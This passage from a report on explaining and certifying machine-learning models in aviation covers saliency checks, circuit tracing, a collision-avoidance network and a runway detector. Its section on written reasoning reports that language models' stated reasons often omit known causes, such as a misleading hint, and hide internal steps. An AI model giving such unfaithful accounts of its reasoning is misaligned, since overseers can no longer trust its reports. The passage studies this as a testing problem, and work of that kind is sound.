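### One small model, several explanations

Suppose that a toy detector measures only the contrast of the painted markings, m, and the contrast of the grass edges, g, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates a score

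s = max(m, g)

and reports a runway if the score is above 0.5. In one image m is 0.9 and g is 0.8, so the score is 0.9 and the detector reports a runway. Engineers who want to know why could use any of the common methods.

| Method | What the engineers do | Result for this image |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Measure how much the score changes when each input changes very slightly | Markings 1, grass 0 |
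| Local surrogate model (LIME), small variations | Vary both inputs by up to 0.04 and fit a simple weighted sum | Markings 1, grass 0 |
| Local surrogate model (LIME), large variations | Vary both inputs evenly from 0 to 1 and fit a simple weighted sum | Markings ½, grass ½ |
| Counterfactual | Find the smallest change that would reverse the report | Both contrasts would have to fall to 0.5 |
| Removal | Set one input to zero | The detector still reports a runway without the markings, and also without the grass |

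Every entry is correct, but an assessor who saw only the saliency map would wrongly think that the detector ignores the grass. On a road with mown verges and no markings (m = 0, g = 0.8), the detector would report a runway. To foresee this, the assessor needs the formula, which is an item-level explanation, and not just a saliency map for one image.

Circuit-level analysis tries to recover the formula by tracing the quantities that the network calculates on the way to its output. The toy network might find the maximum in two steps:

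d = max(0, m − g), then s = g + d.

In the example, d is 0.1 and the score is 0.8 + 0.1. An engineer can test this breakdown by forcing d to zero inside the network, which should lower the score to 0.8.

A rival account, in which s = m + max(0, g − m), is false but gives the same score as the network for every possible image, so comparing outputs on ordinary images cannot reveal the error. Blocking the grass signal inside the network, at the last step of the example, would reveal it. According to the rival account, the grass adds nothing at that step, so the score should stay at 0.9, but in the real network it would drop to 0.1.

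### A processor with a known design

Researchers usually don't know the true mechanism of a large network, so they can't check an explanation against it. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the methods neuroscientists use on brains to a system that people understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor in the Apple I.

Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the games as an animal's behaviours, with the advantage of being able to record every transistor and wire at every moment.

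One of their experiments imitated studies of brain damage by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game. With 1,565 of the transistors, all three games still started. Another 1,560 stopped all three, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one transistor more than the chip has.) The few dozen transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* carry out simple operations such as addition, but someone who did not know the design might conclude that they were responsible for that game. The pattern would probably change with a different set of games.

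The other methods had similar results. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none was directly connected with brightness. A statistical test of which parts of the chip influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of calculations, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. These matches were correct but revealed very little about how the chip processes information.

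The methods found real structure, but they did not produce the account that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, passes numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. Lack of data cannot have been the reason, because the researchers had complete access to the processor. An applicant has the same access to a neural network, and some of the same methods are used on networks, including switching parts off and looking for parts whose activity follows a concept.

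The experiment covered only the first seconds of three games, and it did not directly test methods designed for neural networks. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, or had known to look for circuits that add. Engineers already have the first advantage with a neural network, because they can control its inputs exactly. But they seldom know which parts to look for, since no textbook describes what a runway detector should contain.

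### Tests with random networks

Researchers can test an explanation method without knowing the true explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so if the saliency map stays the same, it cannot have depended on that learning.

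They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95 per cent of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot explain how images relate to those labels.

The simple gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which shows which regions of the image matter in the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative influences as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the network's parameters were randomized, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. A crisp outline of a runway could therefore come from the image and not from the model that detects runways. Maps from some other methods still showed a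 recognizable bird after much of the network was randomized, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map.

Later work showed that the results of these tests also need careful interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image combined several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that uninformative maps can score very well. It also showed that randomizing the upper layers largely preserves the strongest signals from the lower layers, so even a faithful map should keep some of its shape.

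The randomization tests can therefore raise serious doubts about a method, but they can't show that a method is faithful or which of two methods is better. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to networks that locate objects in images, which is close to what the runway detector does. The tests take little effort to run, and an assessor could reasonably ask an applicant to run them on the detector and explain any saliency map that barely changes under randomization.

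Other explanation methods share this problem with saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made very many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar results in which the main families of explanation methods, including circuit-level ones, produced plausible explanations of random neural networks.

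A probe is a simple model trained to read a concept off a network's internal numbers. It can show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. In one example, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random parameters. A probe could then tell positive from negative reviews to some extent, although the language model had learned nothing about reviews. Presumably enough information about the words remained after the random calculations.

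The paper recommends also applying each method to a randomized copy of the network, and treating a finding as real only if it clearly exceeds what the copy produces. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The comparison does not help when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well. Large networks often have more than one pathway that is sufficient to produce an output, such as those for the markings and the grass in the toy detector. If engineers switch off one pathway, another can take over, and they may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. To address this, the paper proposes a wider range of targeted experiments inside the network.

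### When the applicant chooses the explanation

Even a method that passes every test leaves the applicant with choices. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan. The customer may want to contest the decision, so the bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest. It might say that a low income counted against the customer, a kind of statement LIME supports. SHAP supports similar statements by comparing the customer with a reference group and dividing the difference in the result among the features. Or the bank might offer a counterfactual, such as that the customer would have received the loan if their income had been €10,000 higher.

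Bordt and colleagues measured how much choice the bank would have. They applied four explanation methods to one prediction about one person, using the same model and data. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of the 12 features, while another method gave the largest weight to the ninth. They also found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features, so the bank could truthfully present whichever one suited it.

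The bank could also change the explanations by changing the model. In one comparison, two kinds of model agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations even for the predictions they agreed on. In another comparison, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a second. A developer can therefore train several models that perform about equally well and submit the one with the most convenient explanations, and nobody could detect this from the explanations alone.

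Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner whose interests conflict with the provider's should ignore the provider's explanations. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must be able to run the model on inputs they choose. But an examiner who can do that can test directly for whatever worries them, which makes the explanation redundant.

Certification is only partly adversarial in this sense. An aircraft maker has strong reasons to avoid crashes, and Bordt and colleagues accept that its engineers can use explanations honestly to find faults. But the maker also wants approval on schedule, and applicants have misled authorities before, deliberately in Volkswagen's case and largely through misjudgement in Boeing's. An engineer may also select saliency maps in good faith, believing that the clearest map is the best one.

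The applicant and the assessor could reduce the problem by agreeing on the method, its settings and the number of images before anyone sees a result. The assessor could then draw the images at random from the operational design domain, and the applicant would have to report every map. The applicant could still choose among models, so the assessor might also ask how many the applicant trained and why it picked this one.

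Explanations are not entirely redundant for the runway detector, because they can suggest more conditions to test directly. For example, if a map highlights the grass, engineers could test the detector in snow. Using explanations to add tests is much safer than using them to rule tests out. If the map is wrong, engineers waste some effort on the snow test but still get good evidence from it, whereas a reassuring map might persuade them to skip the test.

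### Tracing computations inside large networks

Researchers have made the most ambitious attempts at circuit-level explanation on language models. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept the model uses.

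Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this hope with artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They generated 3,200 features as directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them at a time. Some features occurred often and others very rarely, as in real models. They then trained four leading types of autoencoder and measured the explained variance, which is

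1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the data).

All four reached about 71 per cent, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best found 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. An assessor who read "71 per cent explained" could easily believe that engineers had identified most of what the model represents. The rare features may matter most for safety, since a detector is more likely to fail in a rare combination of conditions than on a clear day.

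Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real language models, whose true features nobody knows. They compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they fixed an important part at random values or kept it close to them. The restricted versions scored nearly the same as the normal ones on the usual measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features seemed, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. The comparison shows that a good score is weak evidence of having found the right features. It does not show that normal autoencoders learn nothing, because in one restricted version each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves a lot of room to learn.

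Experiments on the original model provide stronger evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes their method. Researchers first build a replacement model by substituting a more interpretable network with 30 million features for parts of the original. For each prompt, they copy how the original moves information between words and add terms that correct the replacement's errors. They then draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

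One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both routes. To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Dallas in the original model, which then named other state capitals. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

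This kind of experiment distinguished the two accounts of the toy detector. The researchers labelled the features before they saw the effects, and the prediction could have failed. They warn that some of their other checks were bound to succeed, because their interventions guarantee certain effects inside the network, so they rely most on changes in the model's final answer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. This is a rough estimate by the method's developers, based on prompts they chose themselves, so it does not mean that they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. They say that even their successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to a third-party summary, Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model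 predicts the same next word as the original model for 50 per cent of prompts.

Such a success rate would be a serious limitation in certification. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a mechanism operates in at least 99 per cent of cases, engineers would have to confirm it in about 300 randomly chosen cases without an exception. If the method worked for only a quarter of them, about 225 would have no usable explanation. These might also be the cases in which the model does something unusual.

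The replacement model can also mislead when its outputs are right. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list. Researchers train the replacement to imitate the original with few active features, which can favour a simpler mechanism than the one the original uses. The interpretability company Goodfire repeated circuit tracing on a simple mechanism and largely confirmed that the method finds real structure, but also saw signs that different kinds of replacement model may break the same computation down differently.

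People outside the company that trained a model can now do such work. In May 2025, Anthropic released a version of the tools for models whose parameters are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). An assessor who had an applicant's parameters could in principle produce independent graphs, so the applicant would no longer control which graphs the assessor sees. Producing them would take considerable expertise, and the tools are for language models, so the runway detector would require different tools.

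### Written reasoning

Language models can also write out reasons for their answers. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the text is also an output of the model. Citing several earlier studies, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that such explanations are often unfaithful to the model's computation, because many plausible stories can justify the same answer.

Engineers can test how faithful a model's written reasoning is by changing something they know affects the answer. For example, they could add a misleading hint to a set of maintenance questions. Suppose the hint changes the model's answer to 200 of them, but the written reasoning mentions the hint in only 80. The other 120 explanations leave out a known cause of the answer, so the reasoning is faithful in this respect in at most 40 per cent of the 200 cases. Engineers could also alter a step in the written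 reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, the model probably did not depend on that step.

Both tests cover only causes that the engineers thought of, but tracing can sometimes reveal others. In the Dallas example, the model used Texas as an intermediate step without writing it down, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method sometimes exposed worrying internal steps that were not clear from the model's response. A written explanation may therefore leave out steps even if every sentence in it is true.

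Some newer models do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. According to studies cited in the salmon paper, these intermediate "thoughts" often do not cause the answer either.

### What certification specialists think

The industrial and academic working group behind Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, had raised many of these problems before most of this research appeared. They ended their chapter on explanations with five open questions:

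1. How can the applicant ensure that operators are able to connect an explanation with what they already know?
2. How can it give them the necessary and sufficient information in the time they have?
3. To what extent does certification need explainability?
4. When is an explanation acceptable, and what could measure the confidence it deserves?
5. How can investigators explain what happened after an accident?

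Delseny and colleagues partly answer the first two questions by considering people's tasks. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automated system needs to know what the system was doing, what it could not handle, and which actions are still available. Reading about the model's internal logic could delay them by seconds they need. A doctor reviewing a computer's diagnosis has more time and needs to know why the model chose that diagnosis over the alternatives. If a system works without human involvement, explanations are mainly useful after a failure, to find the cause and how many other situations it affects.

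On the fourth question, they found no reliable way to show that an explanation of a machine-learning model is correct. They also describe a dilemma in which a nearly complete causal model of what a network does could be used in place of the network. But an incomplete explanation can still be useful. An assessor who learned only that the toy detector can report a runway from grass edges alone would know enough to demand a change.

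Specialists were still divided three years later. Between January and March 2024, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 people who knew about both certification and explainable AI (XAI), and who came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland (*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, 2024). All the participants thought transparency was important, and several had used explanation methods to find errors in models or to check during development that a model behaved plausibly.

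The participants disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected it to be minor, because certification would rest mainly on performance thresholds and because explanations of complex models are either unreliable or too complicated to help. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, argued that anything that exposes dangerous defects belongs in certification, as one piece of evidence alongside testing and formal proof. Almost all agreed that nobody can really measure explainability, at least not without user studies. The participants knew of SHAP's weaknesses, but many developers use it because it is free and easy to apply.

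Two participants pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence is true of the product, and have no process for checking that it is. An honest manufacturer that uses an explanation method can submit false evidence without knowing it. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that its explanations are correct, which current methods hardly allow, or the certifier has to examine how the manufacturer produced them. Aviation has a precedent for this in its rules on the software tools that engineers use to design custom chips.

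Another participant said ordinary software testing assumes that one example can stand for a whole class of similar inputs, and that a competent programmer does not make completely unpredictable mistakes. Neither assumption holds for a trained model, because engineers cannot easily tell which images the network processes similarly, and no programmer wrote its rules.

The interviews are a good source of practical objections, but they are too few to show how common each opinion is. Fresz and colleagues recruited the 15 participants, all from one region, through their own networks. Their view that further interviews with similar experts would have added nothing seems optimistic, and regulators elsewhere may have different views. The car industry's standard ISO 21448, for instance, already recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data, and Fresz and colleagues note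 that developers can make this a pass-or-fail test.

### Checking models against physical laws

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are much more optimistic. They propose that engineers certify models partly by checking whether their reasoning agrees with known physics, and describe this as a move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". Their framework has three parts:

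- Engineers compare explanations with conservation laws, stability properties and other established knowledge about the system.
- They put the model into unfamiliar or extreme conditions and watch whether the explanations stay stable, which might reveal a weakness before the model's accuracy falls.
- They treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

The proposal is most convincing for systems that people can describe with good equations. If a model predicts the airflow around a wing, engineers can ask whether its predictions conserve mass and whether they depend on the regions of the flow known to cause drag. A model that relied on something physically irrelevant would be suspect even if its test results were excellent.

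Such laws cover only part of the runway detector's task. A runway 45 metres wide fills an angle of about 1.7 degrees from 1,500 metres away and about 3.4 degrees from 750 metres. If the landing aid estimates distance, the estimate should halve when the apparent width doubles. This check is useful, but engineers can do it from the outputs alone, without explaining the network. No law of physics specifies how worn markings look in the rain, or that a detector must not use the grass.

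Judging explanations by whether they make physical sense is also risky. Guided backpropagation produced sensible-looking maps even for networks with random parameters. If a map highlights the right part of the airflow, the model may have learned the right physics, or the method may be picking out prominent structures in the data regardless of what the model does. Engineers would have to repeat the analysis on a randomized model to tell the difference. Similarly, if explanations vary from case to case, the model may be uncertain or the method may be unstable.

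Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be illusory and that researchers must first test them for faithfulness and stability. They list methods for validating explanations as future research. They do not report any certification project that has used their framework.

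## Which assumptions behind the hardware practices hold for trained models

An applicant who cannot explain a neural network to an assessor might point to the processor underneath it. The chip maker keeps most of the design secret, and authorities approve the processor anyway. Set out in steps, the argument for treating the network the same way is:

1. Assessors do not fully understand the processors they approve.
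2. They are justified in approving them because of other evidence, such as usage domains, errata, service records, tests and safety nets.
3. The conditions that make this evidence sufficient for processors also hold for trained models.
4. The same kind of evidence should therefore be sufficient for trained models.

The first premise is hardly in dispute. The second is more doubtful, since Condra and colleagues thought it difficult or impossible to define objective methods for showing that bought-in chips are safe. But if it is false, authorities should worry about their chips as well, and the comparison gives them no reason to single out models. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3. The hardware practices rely on at least six conditions:

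- Someone has written down what the device should do, independently of the device.
- Someone designed it for reasons that others can inspect, or that the designers can vouch for.
- The applicant can mark off the part in use and switch off the rest.
- All copies have the same faults, so fault lists and service records grow over time.
- The device behaves in use as it did in tests.
- A system outside the device can catch the remaining errors.

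Some trained models meet these conditions much better than others, as two networks designed for aircraft show.

### A collision-avoidance system and a runway detector

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it takes in the distance, direction, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft (the "intruder"), the speed of its own aircraft, the time until the two are at the same height, and its previous advice. It then advises its own aircraft to carry on ("clear of conflict") or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Its developers calculated a score for each option in advance and stored the scores in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older avionics.

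*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,300 parameters. In simulated encounters, networks of this kind performed as well as the table, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018).

The hypothetical landing aid closely resembles a real prototype. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for small aircraft that Daedalean developed and studied jointly with the FAA. One network finds runways in the image from a camera under the wing, and a second locates the edges of the chosen runway. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position using the runway's width and slope from a database.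 EASA had already used this system as an example in its first project with Daedalean.

### Is the intended function written down?

The ACAS Xu networks have an unusually complete specification, because the table gives the right answer for every situation it lists. Engineers can also write general rules for the advice and try to prove that the networks obey them, as Katz and colleagues did with a program called Reluplex. An artificial neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the program has fixed which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear equations. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), too many to try. Reluplex instead searches for an input that would break the rule and fixes a neuron's state only when it has to. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for all inputs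 in the stated range, including untested ones.

| Rule | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; the program ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 for each rule | Proved for all |
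| The advice is consistent in a particular region, such as a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left (four rules) | 1 for each rule | Proved for all |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | The program ran out of time |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

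The program rounds numbers as it calculates, so Katz and colleagues do not consider its proofs completely reliable. The failure of the last rule revealed a case where the network disagreed with the table, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown and retraining was supposed to remove. Katz and colleagues consider the 35 other failures acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. They may well be right, but an assessor should be wary when a developer relaxes a requirement after a network has failed it.

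Proving the first rule for 41 networks took about 4.6 days of computing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses these networks as a benchmark but gives competing programs only 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

Nobody has such a table for the runway detector. Daedalean's operating limits require the aircraft to be between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway, on a glide path of 2.5 to 8 degrees, and less than 5 degrees to the side. The limits on appearance are much vaguer than these geometric ones. The runway must be "fairly maintained", with clearly visible markings and enough contrast to stand out from its surroundings. A person can apply these descriptions, but they are not precise enough for a program to check an image against them. As with interference channels, nobody can show that a list of the relevant conditions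 is complete.

The right output is easier to specify. If engineers know where the runway and the aircraft were, they can calculate where the runway's edges should appear in an image and mark the model's answer right or wrong. But a proof like those for ACAS Xu would also need a definition of the inputs.

### Did anyone have reasons for the design?

A chip's engineers chose each circuit for a purpose and could explain it to an assessor if their company allowed it, whereas nobody chose the parameters of the ACAS Xu networks. This matters less than it might, because people can give reasons for the table that the networks were trained to approximate. Its developers used a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft to calculate the advice that would best prevent collisions without causing too many needless alerts. An assessor can question the model's assumptions, then compare the networks'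 answers with the table without knowing how the networks produce them.

Daedalean's engineers cannot give reasons for their network's parameters either, but they can explain how they divided up the task. The network marks the runway's edges in an image rather than estimating the position directly, so a person can compare its output with the picture. Conventional software then calculates the position from the edges. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the edges look right and the database is correct, the calculated position must be right too, however the network found the edges.

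This guarantee is looser than it sounds. Suppose that a runway 30 metres wide is 3,000 metres away and appears 40 pixels wide in the image. If the network draws it two pixels too narrow, the software calculates a distance of

3,000 × 40 / 38 ≈ 3,160 metres.

A pilot would hardly notice an error of two pixels, but it makes the distance wrong by 160 metres. If the database gives the width as 45 metres instead of 30, the software calculates a distance of 4,500 metres, even though the edges look perfect.

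The design still helps the assessor a lot, because only the networks' work, from pixels to edges, lacks reasons that someone can inspect. For that part, Daedalean can vouch for the data and the training but not the resulting parameters.

### Can the applicant bound the part in use?

The ACAS Xu networks take only a few numbers as inputs, each with a stated range, so ordinary software can reject inputs outside those ranges. The system uses only one of the 45 networks at a time, depending on its previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same height. If the aircraft are level with each other and stay that way, it needs only five of the networks. Engineers can remove or lock out individual networks because they are separate parts, unlike the many functions that share parameters within one large network.

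A narrower domain can make a proof possible, but it can also exclude most of the uses people care about. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, proved that a modified ACAS Xu avoids every near-collision, under ideal conditions, if the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Software in the modified system rounds the inputs to fixed steps before they reach the network, which leaves a finite number of cases. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. At speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and Bak and Tran found a near-collision in the original system as well.

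An applicant could easily enforce some of the runway detector's limits. The sun must be more than 5 degrees above the horizon, and software can calculate its elevation from the time and place. Satellite navigation can supply the distance and the approach angle. However, one purpose of Daedalean's system is to back up satellite navigation, so the distance and angle checks would be unavailable when the system was most needed.

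Software cannot look up whether the runway's markings are visible or whether the runway stands out from its surroundings. For such conditions, Daedalean relies on out-of-distribution detection, which estimates statistically whether an image resembles those for which the system's performance guarantees hold. It will miss some unsuitable images. A processor's configuration check is much stricter because it compares each setting with a stored copy and detects any difference.

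### Do all copies have the same faults?

A frozen network is a file, so engineers can copy it exactly and use a checksum to confirm that it has not changed. This is an advantage over chips, which manufacturers often revise without every customer noticing. Any fault that one airline finds in a network is present in every copy of that version.

A useful fault list also has to say which inputs each fault affects. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for simplified versions of ACAS Xu and a related system that gives climb and descent advice. They ran their networks on every situation in the original table and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the software checks this list of corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. They call the combination a "Safety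 Net", but the corrections are part of the system, unlike the safety nets around processors, which are external safeguards.

The version for turns covers about 2.15 million situations. Its 40 networks are right in 99.65 per cent of them, and a list of about 7,500 corrections covers the rest. That list amounts to complete errata with a remedy for every fault, which no maker of a complex processor can offer. But it is complete only for those 2.15 million situations. The software rounds a real encounter to the nearest of them, and the guarantee does not cover whether the advice for that situation is good enough for the actual encounter.

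It is also unclear why this simplified system needs networks. The software gives advice only for listed situations, so it could store the best advice for each one in a single byte. That would take about 2 megabytes, whereas the networks and corrections together take about 5. Networks may be more useful for the full ACAS Xu, for which Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion situations per network. Engineers could still check all of these in less than seven hours per network, assuming each takes 20 microseconds, the time measured for the simplified system on an ordinary processor.

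Faults in the runway detector are harder to describe than the Pentium's. Engineers who knew the Pentium's faulty cells could work out all the risky divisors. An airline can report that the detector missed the runway at a certain airport one winter afternoon, but it can't say which other images would cause the same error.

The effects of a fix are also harder to contain, because engineers usually correct a network by retraining it, which can change every parameter and cause errors on images that it previously handled well. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes such an update as replacing one static model with another. The service record then starts again, as it does for a corrected chip. Suppose that 200 aircraft each make 1,000 landings a year with the detector. After a year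 without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5 per 100,000 landings. If the company retrained the network every three months, the upper limit for each version would never fall below 6 per 100,000.

### Does behaviour in tests match behaviour in use?

A frozen network on suitable hardware gives the same output for the same input in tests and in use, unless someone has programmed it to recognize tests, as Volkswagen's engineers did with their emissions software. But the inputs may differ between tests and use, and so may the events that follow each output.

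Katz and colleagues checked rules about single pieces of advice. A real encounter involves several in succession, and each changes where the aircraft are when the next is given. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified whole encounters for simplified systems. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the 45 ACAS Xu networks always prevent a collision. Bak and Tran then showed that no such proof is possible for the system's full range of speeds.

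The analysis started from near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same height, and worked backwards one second at a time to find what could have led to them. It made every assumption in the system's favour, including perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, it usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range but was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

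Random simulations alone would have made the system look safer than it is. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters. When the difference in height was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none. In 150 million encounters of this second kind, every near-collision involved an aircraft flying at less than 350 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

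These results do not show whether the fault is in the networks or the table. If the table gives the same advice as the networks, a network that copies it perfectly will lead to the same near-collision. If Shirriff is right that the table in the Pentium's divider correctly followed a wrong specification, the divider failed in this way.

With the runway detector, the main difficulty is that test images may not resemble those in use. In March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated its prototype to FAA staff in Florida on 18 approaches, some of them to runways that it had not used in training. The tests included steep approaches, aggressive manoeuvres and a landing as darkness fell. Balduzzi and colleagues, who work for Daedalean, report that the system performed well and that they understood its failures well. But the out-of-distribution detection was unfinished and switched off, although EASA and Daedalean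 call it an "essential prerequisite" in their joint report for checking that inputs fit the expected distribution. Also, even 18 perfect approaches would only support a failure rate below about 15 per cent.

A mathematical guarantee would be better, and Vidot and colleagues describe formulas that limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In a basic version, for a model with k parameters of 32 bits each and m independent training examples, the difference in error rate is at most

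√((32k × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2m)

with 95 per cent confidence. A network with a million parameters would need about 110 billion independent images to bring this down to one percentage point. Sharper formulas exist, but EASA acknowledges that they too are usually too loose for large networks, as Christensen and colleagues note. These guarantees also assume that new images come from the same distribution as the training images, which is exactly what is in doubt at an unfamiliar airport.

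### Can an outer system catch what remains?

Collision avoidance is used only when other means have failed to keep aircraft apart, so few safeguards remain if it fails too. The corrections that Christensen and colleagues add to their networks catch disagreements with the table but not mistakes in the table. An independent monitor could project both flight paths forward and block a turn that led towards the intruder. This might have prevented the case in which ACAS Xu turned its aircraft back into danger. But the monitor would have to determine which turn was safer, so it would become a second collision-avoidance system that also needed approval.

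The runway detector has better protection, at least when there is a pilot who can compare the marked edges with the view outside and break off the landing. Daedalean's operating limits end the guidance 0.3 nautical miles, or about 560 metres, before the runway. At 35 metres per second, that leaves the pilot 16 seconds to notice an error before the aircraft reaches the runway. But Balduzzi and colleagues also consider a fully autonomous aircraft, in which nobody would check the edges. If satellite navigation has also failed, the aircraft has lost the most obvious independent check on its position.

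| Hardware practice | Counterpart for a trained model | Remaining gap for ACAS Xu | Remaining gap for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Table of right answers, rules to prove, labelled images | The table itself may be wrong | Nobody can describe all the images it must handle |
| Designers' reasons | Reasons for the data, training and division of the task | None for the parameters, though engineers can check the answers | None for how the networks get from pixels to edges |
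| Usage domain | Limits on inputs and operating conditions | The proof of safety covers only very fast aircraft | Software cannot reliably check some limits, such as clear markings |
| Errata | List of inputs with wrong outputs | Complete only for listed situations, in a simplified system | Nobody knows which other images a fault affects |
| Service record | Record of one frozen version | Retraining restarts it | The same, and new airports bring new kinds of image |
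| Tests on the actual device | Tests of the model within the whole system | Random tests miss rare near-collisions | Test images may not represent future ones |
| Safety net | Monitor, pilot or backup | Little stands behind a last resort | Weaker without a pilot or satellite navigation |

Premise 3 therefore holds fairly well for the ACAS Xu networks, although meeting the conditions did not make the system safe. It fails for the runway detector, mainly because nobody can specify its inputs or show that the tests represent them. Exact copies and outer safeguards reduce the risk, but the assessor cannot use them to determine how often the detector will be wrong.

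### Models whose failure does little harm

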